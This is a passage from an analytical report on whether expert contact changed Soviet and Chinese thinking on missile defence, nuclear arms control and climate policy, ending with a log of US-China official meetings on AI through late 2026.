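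Soviet engineers could also have discovered the technical problems themselves while building the system around Moscow. Soviet beliefs would then have changed, but not because of the talks. This would not explain the treaty, because a government that has lost faith in its own interceptors can stop building them without one. It needs a treaty only if it worries about the other side's. Adler notes that Soviet leaders thought the Americans had a strong technological lead, so Kosygin could have gone on believing that defence was moral and still wanted to stop the Americans from building a better system. His government had to give up little under the treaty, because it could keep the system around Moscow.

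Rough parity explains the timing well. For most of the 1960s, the United States had far more long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders had little reason to agree to limits that would keep them behind. By the end of the decade they had largely caught up, and they could want a treaty that confirmed them as equals without changing their beliefs about nuclear weapons. Parity explains less well why the two sides agreed on missile defence so much faster than on offensive missiles. In 1971, talks on offensive forces were deadlocked, while the Soviet negotiators had accepted low limits on defences as soon as the Americans proposed them. This is some evidence that Soviet thinking about defences in particular had changed. It is also consistent with Soviet fear of the American programme, since the US Senate had voted money for a new system, Safeguard, only eight months before the proposal.

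The vice president broke a tie in that vote, and domestic protest helps explain why it was so close. Jeffrey Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, combined statistics with case studies and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant cause of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. Summarising his earlier research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) says that protesters could put a subject on the agenda but had little influence on the details once negotiations were under way. Protest can explain a change in American policy without any change in Soviet beliefs. This explanation partly overlaps with Adler's, though, because many of the critics were scientists. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence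 opposed it.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) presents the most serious challenge to treating the treaty as proof of shared understanding. It distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. In the Nixon administration, Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, wanted to limit missile defences because they accepted the argument about stability. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, rejected it. They thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted all twelve planned Safeguard sites.

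The Senate vote persuaded Laird and Packard that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites, so they began to favour strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow. When the Senate seemed ready to pay for more sites in 1970, they regretted the offer of strict limits, and in 1971 the Defense Department insisted on four American bases for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality. Even so, the officials who sought advantage won the freedom to continue research and a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American politics changed, while Smith and Rogers saw it as a lasting limit on a dangerous technology.

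In Maurer's account, Laird and Packard supported the treaty while rejecting the theory behind it, even though that theory began in the United States. The Soviet signature therefore does not show that Soviet leaders believed the theory. Maurer says the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed, and he sees some reason to think Soviet leaders were still seeking a margin of superiority.

### What Soviet sources document

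Communist Party files record the contact, including the dates on which officials considered sending delegations. There is also fairly good evidence that it changed what Soviet scientists believed. In March 1983, Reagan announced the plan for a missile defence that critics called Star Wars. A few months later, a committee of Soviet scientists led by Velikhov wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired. They recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Jeremy Stone, the federation's executive director, drafted the reply, which said they had not. He had argued for a treaty on five earlier visits to Moscow.

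The committee was looking for American allies, so it had a reason to be generous in its account of the past. Its members' arguments at home are more convincing evidence. In 1983, Velikhov, an expert on powerful lasers, led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences. The next year, two of his deputies, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, led a study that concluded that cheap countermeasures would serve the Soviet Union better than a copy of the American programme. They were opposing Soviet projects in front of people who wanted to build them, as Mr Lin would have to do before his executives and planners.

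Gorbachev took their advice. In September 1985, he told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy" and that it could "whip up the arms race in all areas". The second remark is close to what McNamara had told Kosygin eighteen years earlier. Gorbachev was speaking to American readers while trying to stop an American programme, so his remarks are weak evidence on their own. But over the next two years he also phased out most of the Soviet programmes he had inherited. Other parts of the state had not accepted the idea. The Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one.

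The best document on whether Pugwash discussions reached the Soviet government is a draft memorandum of September 1972, which Evangelista found among Millionshchikov's papers in the academy's archive. It reviews fifteen years of Pugwash for the academy's leadership and describes the meetings as a place where people who knew the problems could talk and then unofficially inform government bodies. It credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov was reporting on the success of his own movement, and six seems a generous count. The memorandum is good evidence that a route into government existed, but it cannot show what Kosygin or the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made of the information.

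The record is weakest on Soviet leaders' reasoning between the Glassboro summit and April 1970. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a conversation with him, reports that the Soviet archives held less on these subjects than one might hope. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, claims that Soviet scientists persuaded the leaders to give missile defence less weight, but he places this in the 1970s and 1980s. That would fit an account in which the leaders signed because of parity, cost and fear of American technology, and accepted the scientists' argument more fully later. It is plausible that the scientists still mattered in 1970 by giving leaders who wanted a deal a respectable reason to start with defences, but nobody has shown this from the leaders' own papers.

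Even this much influence took a great deal of contact. Pugwash held twelve conferences in less than seven years, all before the Doty group first met. Most of the Soviet participants who mattered were senior physicists with official posts, and they were listening to other physicists, the kind of speaker Checkel thought most likely to persuade. Kosygin, by contrast, heard the argument from his rival's defense secretary at a summit and rejected it. Evangelista cautions anyone who wants to repeat the experience with China that unofficial meetings between Soviets and Americans were rare enough to be special, while Chinese and American scientists have had far more contact.

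## Did contact change Chinese thinking about nuclear arms control?

In 1980, China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms treaties. Until then, Beijing had mostly dismissed arms control as a way for the two superpowers to keep their lead. The American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* describes China as "intensely skeptical" of the system before US engagement. By the end of 1996, China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, stopped testing nuclear weapons and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

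According to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001), US and Chinese officials had begun to discuss arms control in the early 1980s. Chinese physicists had been visiting Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, since 1978. Contact preceded restraint, as the four-link account requires. The evidence is also better than for the Soviet Union, because a scholar could interview many of the people involved soon afterwards.

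### Diplomats who copied, and diplomats who came round

In *Learning versus Adaptation*, a January 1996 article, Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether changes in Chinese arms control policy came from learning or adaptation, and concluded that it was mostly adaptation. China had signed agreements that required little of it and resisted those that would limit its own forces, and its strategists still saw world politics as a contest in which every state looks after itself.

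Eight months later, China signed the test ban, which was harder to dismiss as a gesture that required little sacrifice. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, and China about 45 (Hecker 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). A ban would preserve that gap in experience.

In *Social States*, Johnston returned to the question with four cases. At the Conference on Disarmament he found mainly mimicry. Chinese diplomats arrived knowing little about how the forum worked and copied other delegations' routines, such as circulating working papers. Such copying can have effects years later. To keep up, Beijing had to train specialists and create posts for them, which gave these people a professional interest in arms control.

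He attributed China's signing of the test ban treaty mainly to concern for status. He judged that foreign rewards and threats could not explain it, and Chinese specialists told him that a responsible major power could not block a treaty most of the world wanted. He gave a similar explanation for China's acceptance of tighter rules on landmines under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. Concern for status has limits, since China stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines altogether.

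Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, says a senior Chinese weapons scientist, Du Xiangwan, told him in March 1994 that China would certainly sign the test ban, but only after a few more tests. China carried out its last test in July 1996 and signed that September. Status may explain why China signed at all, but its leaders first made sure they had the warhead designs they needed.

Johnston found persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that Southeast Asian governments launched in 1994. The Chinese foreign ministry officials who handled it were wary at first, expecting other countries to use it against China. By the late 1990s, some of them were defending this kind of dialogue inside their own government. That is close to the hostile-audience test for Mr Lin, and it is the best evidence in the book that meetings changed what Chinese officials thought. The change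 was the deepest Johnston found, but only a small group was persuaded, and the forum demanded less than the others he studied. It worked by consensus and asked nobody to give up a weapon. Beijing also had less reason to suspect the hosts, who were small neighbours, than to suspect Washington.

### A dictionary of a thousand terms

American and Chinese scientists were meeting separately from the diplomats. Since about 1988, the arms control committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, has held talks with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, whose members include people from the nuclear weapons programme. In 2008, the two groups published the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which contains about 1,000 terms and was meant to remove obstacles to diplomacy "where unambiguous understanding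 is essential".

According to the National Academies, the dictionary led to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom delivered to the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few unofficial talks have led so clearly to a text issued by governments, although it took seven years.

The word "deterrence" shows why such a book is useful. American strategists usually mean a threat that stops an opponent from doing something, and they call a threat that forces him to act "compellence." The usual Chinese translation, *weishe* (威慑), combines characters for might and for frightening someone, and Chinese military writers use it for both kinds of threat. An American general who promises to "strengthen deterrence" in Asia may think he is reassuring everyone, while a Chinese officer hears that the Americans intend to bully his country. An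 interpreter who knows the difference can prevent a quarrel by adding a sentence of explanation.

Chinese and American officials could agree on a dictionary definition of "strategic stability", understand each other very well, and still disagree about American policy. In the narrow American sense, the term means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons in peacetime. An American official who accepts that definition might say that the interceptors in Alaska are there to stop a few North Korean missiles and do not affect stability with China. A Chinese official who accepts the same definition could answer that the same interceptors could hit Chinese missiles, and ask whether Washington accepts that China must always be able to retaliate. American governments have avoided saying plainly that they do.

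Chinese and American officials may also start from different ideas of what arms control is for. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) reviews the two countries' differing assumptions about international relations before it discusses any treaty, because those assumptions shape how each approaches cooperation. *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in *International Security*, describes a distinct Chinese arms control tradition alongside the classical theory that scholars derived from US–Soviet experience. If that is right, Americans sometimes mistook disagreement for a failure to learn.

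### What the weapons laboratories taught

The exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories came closest to the conditions for persuasion, because specialists were discussing practical problems with each other. The exchanges went furthest on safeguards, the methods of measuring, recording and guarding nuclear material to prevent its loss. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to study safeguards. Hecker writes that these scientists formed the foundation of China's safeguards system, which they first applied at two nuclear power plants. All four links are visible in this case. China had joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and Hecker says its work there was essential too.

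In 1994, the State Department approved a formal programme with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, describes the programme from the viewpoint of a project manager at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories involved. In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how laboratories help a government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. At the end, a representative of the academy said that its scientists needed a similar role in China, because they knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us".

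China's State Council issued new rules on nuclear exports in the same week as the workshop, but the government must have drafted them earlier. American officials were holding their own talks with Beijing on export controls at the time, and those talks are a more likely influence. At most, the workshop could help China enforce rules it had already decided to make.

The Chinese side also turned down some proposals. The Americans suggested a joint study of mining tremors to help tell them apart from nuclear tests, but the academy said this was outside its work. A second institute, which had run China's tests, refused because the data might reveal how powerful past explosions had been. Weapons work also continued despite the friendly contact. Hecker visited the academy's headquarters in Mianyang in October 1994 and found its scientists candid and much like his own. He learned only later that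 China had tested a nuclear device that same week, and that the test had helped it move towards more advanced warheads.

American law and suspicion also limited the teaching. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. Agnew passed on the request, but the Department of Energy refused it, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. A safer Chinese arsenal would have benefited both countries, but sharing the locks would also have revealed something about American weapons.

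The programme ended over espionage. In January 1999, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in a classified report that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American warheads. The story reached the newspapers within weeks, and both governments shut the exchanges down. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets by spying, and that these secrets had probably helped its designers choose promising paths. It also warned against ending scientific contacts. A Livermore laboratory paper, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, replied that elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the start and that the benefits were only beginning.

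In 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. His superior, General Qian Shaojun, required a letter from the Americans stating that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the exchanges between the weapons laboratories never restarted. The Chinese scientists insisted on the letter partly for personal reasons. Many people in China had believed the Cox report, and some of the scientists felt that even their families now thought they had copied their life's work.

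Cooperation did revive with China's civilian nuclear institutes, and American and Chinese teams improved the protection of radioactive material at eleven facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Chinese institutions seem to have kept what they had learned before the quarrel, and civilian agencies were willing to learn more. Hecker cannot say how much of this knowledge the military side adopted, because the Americans lost their direct connection in the break, and with it much of their ability to find out what the Chinese had learned. His admission carries some weight because he helped create the programme and wants it to look worthwhile.

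Some contact continued throughout, as scientists from the Chinese weapons academy kept meeting the National Academies' committee and university experts such as John Lewis of Stanford. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related subjects, so the talks had always reached a small part of the institution.

### Six hundred and twenty warheads

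None of this has brought China into an agreement that limits its nuclear forces. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and that its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China's stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to a little over 600 in 2024 and will probably exceed 1,000 by 2030. Growth may have slowed, since SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025. Even 1,000 would be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

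In September 2020, the CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore laboratory, brought together a dozen experts each from the United States and China to review two decades of dialogue on nuclear weapons. Its report records frustration that China would not agree to official talks.

Another 1996 article by Johnston, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, estimated that China could already build a force two to three times as large. Whether it did so would depend on money, technology, Chinese thinking about nuclear doctrine, China's commitment to arms control agreements, and US decisions about its own weapons.

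Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources and attributes the buildup mainly to American weapons. In his account, Chinese leaders have always sized their force against whichever country they saw as the main threat. They built the force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities and stopped expanding it once it could. It had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to an ally. After 2011, they came to see the United States as the main adversary and worried that an American first strike, with missile defences to intercept any surviving Chinese missiles, could leave them unable to retaliate.

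This is the objection to missile defences that American scientists put to their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, and one answer is to build more missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American strike would destroy 80 per cent of the Chinese missiles that can reach America, and that the United States has 40 interceptors to stop the rest. If China has 20 missiles, the interceptors can stop all four survivors. If it has 300, 60 survive, and 20 get through even if every interceptor hits. A Chinese planner who fully accepts the theory of strategic stability can therefore use it to argue for more missiles.

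Chinese officials who complain about missile defence are making an old American argument that the US government no longer accepts, having left the ABM Treaty in 2002. They may not have learned it from Americans, though. According to Zhang, the idea that a small nuclear force is enough if it can retaliate dates from Mao and Zhou Enlai in the 1950s, long before the meetings began.

China's nuclear build-up refutes the strong version of the claim that talks change understanding, where nuclear limits are concerned. Decades of contact produced experts, a shared vocabulary and some mutual respect, but not the agreement that was supposed to follow. The build-up is much weaker evidence of what Chinese officials understand, because a government could have built those silos whether it had learned nothing or had learned the theory thoroughly.

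That defence can go too far. If warhead cuts would prove that talks work but growth does not prove that they fail, no outcome could count against the claim. A fairer test separates measures that help China whatever the Americans do, such as guarding plutonium properly, from those that help only if the Americans are restrained too, such as a ceiling on warheads. Contact changed how China guards plutonium but changed very little on warhead ceilings. Most proposals for AI fall somewhere between the two, with shutdown tests closer to plutonium security and limits on training closer to warhead ceilings.

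On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable and no plan for talks on limiting weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*, Trump told reporters the next day that China would catch up with the United States within ten years.

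## Did climate talks change how Chinese officials saw climate risk?

In April 2009, Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, proposed that China promise to cut its carbon emissions. A Chinese delegate at the UN climate talks in Bonn replied that Hu lacked "any common sense of history". At the time, some officials believed that rich countries wanted to limit Chinese emissions to slow China's growth, according to *Nine key moments that changed China's mind about climate change* (Liu 2021), which draws on interviews with Chinese experts. In September 2020, Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China aimed to reach carbon neutrality before 2060.

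Contact over nuclear weapons never produced a reversal like that, so climate is better evidence for the view that talks change minds. Official documents also let us date the steps in the climate reversal.

### From the weather service to the head of state

In 1988, China set up a national committee to coordinate research on global environmental change, according to the National Academies. *Chinese Climate-Change Policy, 1988-2013* (2014) recounts that the central government then saw climate change as a scientific question with a diplomatic side and limited its policies to research. The government created its first special climate bodies in 1990, according to its white paper *China's policies and actions on climate change* (2008), published by China Daily.

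In 1998, the government moved climate policy from the China Meteorological Administration to its economic planners, who also ran energy policy. *Seizing policy windows* (Aamodt and Stensdal, 2017) dates the view of climate change as a development issue from that transfer. That November, Zhang spoke for the planning commission about both the climate treaty and sustainable development to a council that advises China on the environment (*Basic Situation on China's Implementation of the Strategy of Sustainable Development*, 1998). Diplomats still had a large role. The Foreign Ministry and the planners led the negotiating team, and academics had a smaller part, according to Dialogue Earth's *Understanding China's climate policy*.

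In June 2005, the eminent scientists Ye Duzheng and Qin Dahe and their colleagues wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee to propose a committee of climate experts. Baark (2023), in *Shaping China's Climate Change Epistemic Community*, reports that the government set up the committee in early 2007. That year, the government also published its first national climate plan and put the premier in charge of a leading group on climate change.

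Climate change was now a national priority, but China still refused to limit its emissions. Before the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, it argued that rich countries should cut theirs first. In a joint announcement with the United States in November 2014, China promised for the first time that its emissions would peak, and it pledged carbon neutrality six years later.

These dates show what the government wrote and which office was in charge, but they may reveal little about what officials believed. Planners treat most subjects as development questions, and would probably have described climate change that way whatever they thought of the science. Conrad (2010) argues that the relative power of government bodies all but determines Chinese climate policy, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In 2018, climate work passed to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (UK government, 2019).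 That ministry was weaker than the planners, yet China made its boldest climate promise two years later.

### Did experts change the policy?

In a 2001 chapter, the American political scientist Elizabeth Economy examined how international regimes, meaning treaties and the bodies that run them, affect Chinese foreign policy-making. She found that they were, in the words of her title, "Broadening Perspectives and Policies… But only to a Point". That limit was clear at the time, when Chinese scientists held senior posts on international panels but their government would not accept any cap on emissions.

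Jost Wübbeke's *The Power of Advice* (2010), a report for the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Norway, assesses how much various research organisations affected each stage of Chinese climate policy-making, and why. Semi-official institutes and certain universities could have a very high impact, for reasons that included administrative links with government, the quality of their knowledge and personal ties. Two of those three are about access, so an institute with good connections and ordinary science might do better than one with excellent science and poor connections.

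Aamodt and Stensdal tried to distinguish climate advocates' influence from coincidence. They interviewed 63 people in China between 2011 and 2016 and compared the country with Brazil and India. They credited advocates with shaping the agenda only if the advocates had framed the problem in a particular way before the government did. For specific policies, they mainly checked whether officials had used the advocates' information or involved them in the drafting. By these standards, advocates influenced the first comprehensive climate policies in all three countries, and in China they did so by cooperating with the government. The researchers asked interviewees to suggest others to interview, which may have led them to people who thought the advocates mattered, although they also spoke to outside experts. Their method also cannot show whether the advocates got their ideas from foreigners.

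Joanna Lewis examined contact with foreigners directly in *Cooperating for the Climate*. According to Legal Planet's *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*, she used 434 bilateral agreements between China and 43 other countries to find out what successful clean-energy projects have in common. One project she counts as a success is the US–China Clean Energy Research Center, which the two governments announced in 2009. The Wilson Center's announcement of a talk about the book, *Cooperating for the Climate with Joanna Lewis*, credits such partnerships, particularly those with the United States, with much of China's clean-energy expansion. That is probably generous, since the announcement is publicity for the book. Even if the claim is right, it concerns technology, and Chinese engineers can learn from Americans how to build a better electric car without changing their minds about how dangerous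 climate change is.

Zhao and Qi (2022), in *Three Decades of Climate Policymaking in China*, describe the whole period as one of policy learning. They think the government learned, among other things, that climate policy has strategic importance and that climate action and economic growth can support each other. The second lesson is a changed belief, so it counts as learning, but a government can learn it from its own solar industry as well as from foreigners.

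### How the science reached ministers

The most important foreign influence on Chinese climate experts may have been the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess published research. Ding Yihui, a Chinese meteorologist, was a vice-chairman of the IPCC's working group on physical science and later co-chaired it for the 2001 report. He was also the first director of China's National Climate Center, where he helped build a network of 700 scientists. Baark describes him as a strong proponent of the view that humans now affected the climate more than natural causes did, a view that people in China accepted only gradually.

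The panel had two advantages over an ordinary conference. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so Chinese officials had to accept each sentence about climate risk or object to it in front of the other governments. Chinese scientists also helped write the reports, so ministers in Beijing could hear the conclusions from people they had appointed. This met Checkel's condition that the speaker belong to the listener's own group.

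Chinese scientists also produced their own assessments. Before Copenhagen, Ding led one to help Chinese negotiators understand what the panel's fourth report meant for the country. Better science did not necessarily make the negotiators more willing to compromise, since they could use it to defend their existing position. *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy* (2022), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, describes experts as supplying "ammunition" for negotiations.

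The clearest example of an idea reaching China's top leaders is a graph. In January 2012, Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, appointed Zou Ji as deputy head of a new government think tank. Zou had been the China director of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation. Xie asked him to plot the major economies' past emissions per person against their income per person. Zou found that emissions rose with income and then fell. They peaked at an income of about $25,000 per person (in 2010 prices) in the United States and about $42,000 in Japan and Australia. Zou argued that China could aim to peak at $14,000, with emissions of 8.3 tonnes per person, compared with about 20 or more in the United States.

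Xie asked where the data came from, then passed the results to Zhang Gaoli, the member of the party's top committee responsible for climate. Zou told Liu that the graph was the basis for China's decision to promise that its emissions would peak. If Zou is right, this case has all four links, although he is judging his own work. Officials who had seen a limit on emissions as a foreign trap came to see it as a stage that rich countries had already passed through. Their goal was still growth, so this was closer to what Nye calls simple learning than to complex learning.

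Xie did not need much persuading. He had run China's environment agency from 1993 to 2005, and in 2004 he supported a plan to subtract environmental damage from official growth figures. He led the climate delegation for more than a decade, starting in 2007. In 2014, he negotiated with the American envoy, Todd Stern, while Zou coordinated the talks between the two countries' leading experts. Zou doubts that pressure from envoys achieves much. He told Liu that China will do what fits its own targets whether or not the Americans raise it.

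Foreign money also contributed to the 2060 pledge. In 2017, Xie won a prize of 20 million Hong Kong dollars (about US$2.5 million) and gave it to Tsinghua University, which used it to set up a climate institute. A year later, Energy Foundation China, a grant-maker registered in California, gave the institute another US$2.5 million. The institute then worked with more than 20 Chinese organisations on how the country could move away from carbon. Liu's anonymous source says that Xie gave Vice Premier Han Zheng a summary of this work in the summer of 2020, and that Han told government departments to study it.

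The researchers estimated that neutrality would cost about 120 trillion yuan over 40 years, or 3 trillion a year, roughly 3 per cent of China's 2020 output. Ma Jun, who directs an environmental research group in Beijing, believes that the leaders decided they could afford it. But Zou, by then president of the foundation that had paid for part of the research, said that no researcher had gone as far as Xi. Experts gave Xi the cost estimate, but he seems to have set the goal himself.

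### Smog, solar panels and reputation

Ma told Liu that smog was China's strongest motive for taking up climate policy, and adelphi's *Bonn climate negotiations* also attributes the change in China's attitude to its domestic interest in fighting pollution. In January 2013, the concentration of fine particles in parts of Beijing reached 933, when the World Health Organization's ideal was 10. The city's children's hospital received more than 7,000 patients in one day, most of them with breathing problems. That September, the government issued a plan to clean the air by restricting pollution and changing the country's energy mix.

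Xi's own writing supports this explanation. As party secretary of Zhejiang province, he wrote 232 short newspaper articles between 2003 and 2007. At least 22 dealt with the environment, but none mentioned climate change. So he was worried about pollution several years before he had any responsibility for climate diplomacy. According to Liu, Chinese leaders before Copenhagen often thought of pollution as their own problem and climate change as a problem for rich countries.

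Smog explains China's 2013 coal restrictions much better than it explains the country's 2060 carbon pledge, because a government can clean the air without cutting carbon. Filters on power stations remove soot but not carbon dioxide, and factories that turn coal into gas can clean the air in distant cities while increasing total carbon emissions. To connect smog with climate change, leaders also had to know that the two shared a cause, and the climate experts had been telling them that.

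Industrial policy explains the timing of the pledge. By 2020, China had 253 gigawatts of solar capacity, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2005, and its companies made about 80 per cent of the world's solar cells. It was also becoming a major producer of batteries and electric cars. Hu had argued in 2009 that a green revolution would help China compete, and by 2020 the government could see this happening. But the industry's growth is hard to separate from contact, because the partnerships Lewis describes involved the same technologies.

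Energy security could be a reason either to cut emissions or to keep burning coal. China imports most of its oil, which is a reason to want electric cars, but it has plenty of coal. A year after the carbon neutrality pledge, at least 20 provinces were suffering blackouts or rationing electricity, and the government was promising energy security alongside climate action.

China's reputation matters as well. It had become known at climate talks as "Mr No", and at Copenhagen even some developing countries stopped treating it as one of them. Ma calls this a shock to how China saw itself. Xi made the neutrality pledge at the United Nations, where other governments would notice it. Concern for status had similarly helped bring China into the test ban treaty. Xi has said that China acts on climate on its own initiative, not because others ask it to, and Chinese officials often repeat this. He would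 probably say this whether he had changed his mind or just did not want to appear to give in to Washington.

Lai compared theories of Chinese climate policy from 1990 to 2021 and found that domestic politics explained the policy best, especially leaders' consolidation of power and their concern for growth. That fits the 2020 decision well, but it explains less about why Xi, once he had the power, used it to make that decision.

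These other factors changed whether limiting emissions served China's interests. In the 1990s, China would have paid for its cuts while other countries received most of the benefit, so cuts, like limits on warheads, made sense only if other countries made them too. By 2020, cleaner air, a large export industry and a smaller oil bill had made much of the work worth doing alone, as guarding plutonium is. Experts helped leaders see this, but their advice was easier to accept because it had come to suit China's other interests.

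### When Washington left

The United States has withdrawn from climate diplomacy twice since 2017, which allows a rough test. If Chinese officials limited emissions mainly because Americans urged them to, we would expect them to have relaxed those limits when the urging stopped.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which almost every country sets itself a climate target. Li Junfeng, who had led the government think tank that hired Zou, said later that "some comrades" immediately asked why China should still limit coal. The government approved several large coal projects that year, and China's emissions, which Li says had been falling, rose for three years. Ma also points to the economic slowdown in 2018, when local officials wanted looser rules regardless of what Washington did.

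In September 2020, Xi pledged that China would reach carbon neutrality, without asking for an American concession in return. The United States was six weeks from formally leaving the Paris Agreement. The pledge is the best evidence in this history that China's climate goal no longer depended on Washington. But Xi may also have seen a chance to make China look more responsible than the United States, in which case the American withdrawal encouraged him.

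The American withdrawal is also an imperfect test, because it applied only to the federal government. The IPCC continued its work, European governments kept pressing China, and American foundations kept funding research there. In 2018, Xie attended the Global Climate Action Summit in San Francisco, which California's governor had helped to organise. At most, the withdrawal shows what happened when contact between the two national governments became much weaker.

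Beijing caused a shorter break in August 2022, when it suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. That November, The Diplomat's *China and the Long Game on Climate* (2022) judged that China was ready to act without bilateral cooperation and without expecting concessions from others.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That September, Xi told a UN climate meeting by video that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. It was China's first promise of an absolute cut, as earlier targets had only required emissions to stop rising or to grow more slowly than the economy. The target was well below what European officials had hoped for. American pressure might have produced a higher figure, but there is no way to check. In Carbon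 Brief's *Dr Sun Yixian on his new database tracking Chinese climate 'leadership'* (July 2026), Sun said it was an open question whether the American shift would lead to new Chinese initiatives.

In both periods, China kept or extended its long-term targets without Washington. The 2017 withdrawal seems to have weakened the officials who wanted to restrict coal in the near term. This fits the view that contact with the US government affected how fast China acted more than it affected China's goals. Dialogue Earth's *Understanding China's domestic agenda can end UN climate gridlock* estimates the gain from all the UN summits at perhaps a few years, which it calls a relatively modest achievement. A gain of a few years could matter much more for AI, because the systems change so quickly.

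### Why AI is a harder case

Climate officials had a standing scientific panel, the IPCC, almost from the start, and governments had to approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The closest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, has appeared only twice, and governments do not approve its wording this way. A Chinese ministry can therefore ignore its findings on loss of control without having to object to them in public.

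The climate panel also had decades of measurements to assess. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously on a mountain in Hawaii since 1958. Chinese weather records showed that the country had warmed by 1.1°C between 1908 and 2007, so an official who distrusted foreign scientists could check with the Meteorological Administration. Researchers have no comparable record for loss of control of AI, only a few years of laboratory tests, often on models that companies have since replaced. Some of the most worrying results come from American companies' own models, which Chinese officials cannot examine for themselves.

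Even with these advantages, Chinese officials took a long time to change their position. China set up its global change committee in 1988, and only in 2014 did it promise that its emissions would peak. Scientists like Ding spent much of those 26 years training people and gaining ministers' trust. The first official US–China talks on AI took place only in 2024.

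## How much have American and Chinese officials talked about AI risk, and who took part?

Public reports confirm only two formal meetings on AI between the American and Chinese governments from November 2023 to early December 2026. One lasted a day, and the other was part of a round of trade talks. The presidents also discussed AI at five summits. Private experts from the two countries met much more often.

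### The official log

| Date | Place | Who led | What they did about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreed to hold official talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Held a one-day meeting |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreed to start a government dialogue |
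| About 20 September 2026 | New York | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | Held an AI dialogue during trade talks |
| Late September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Agreed on an incident channel and another round in November |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A further round, unconfirmed |

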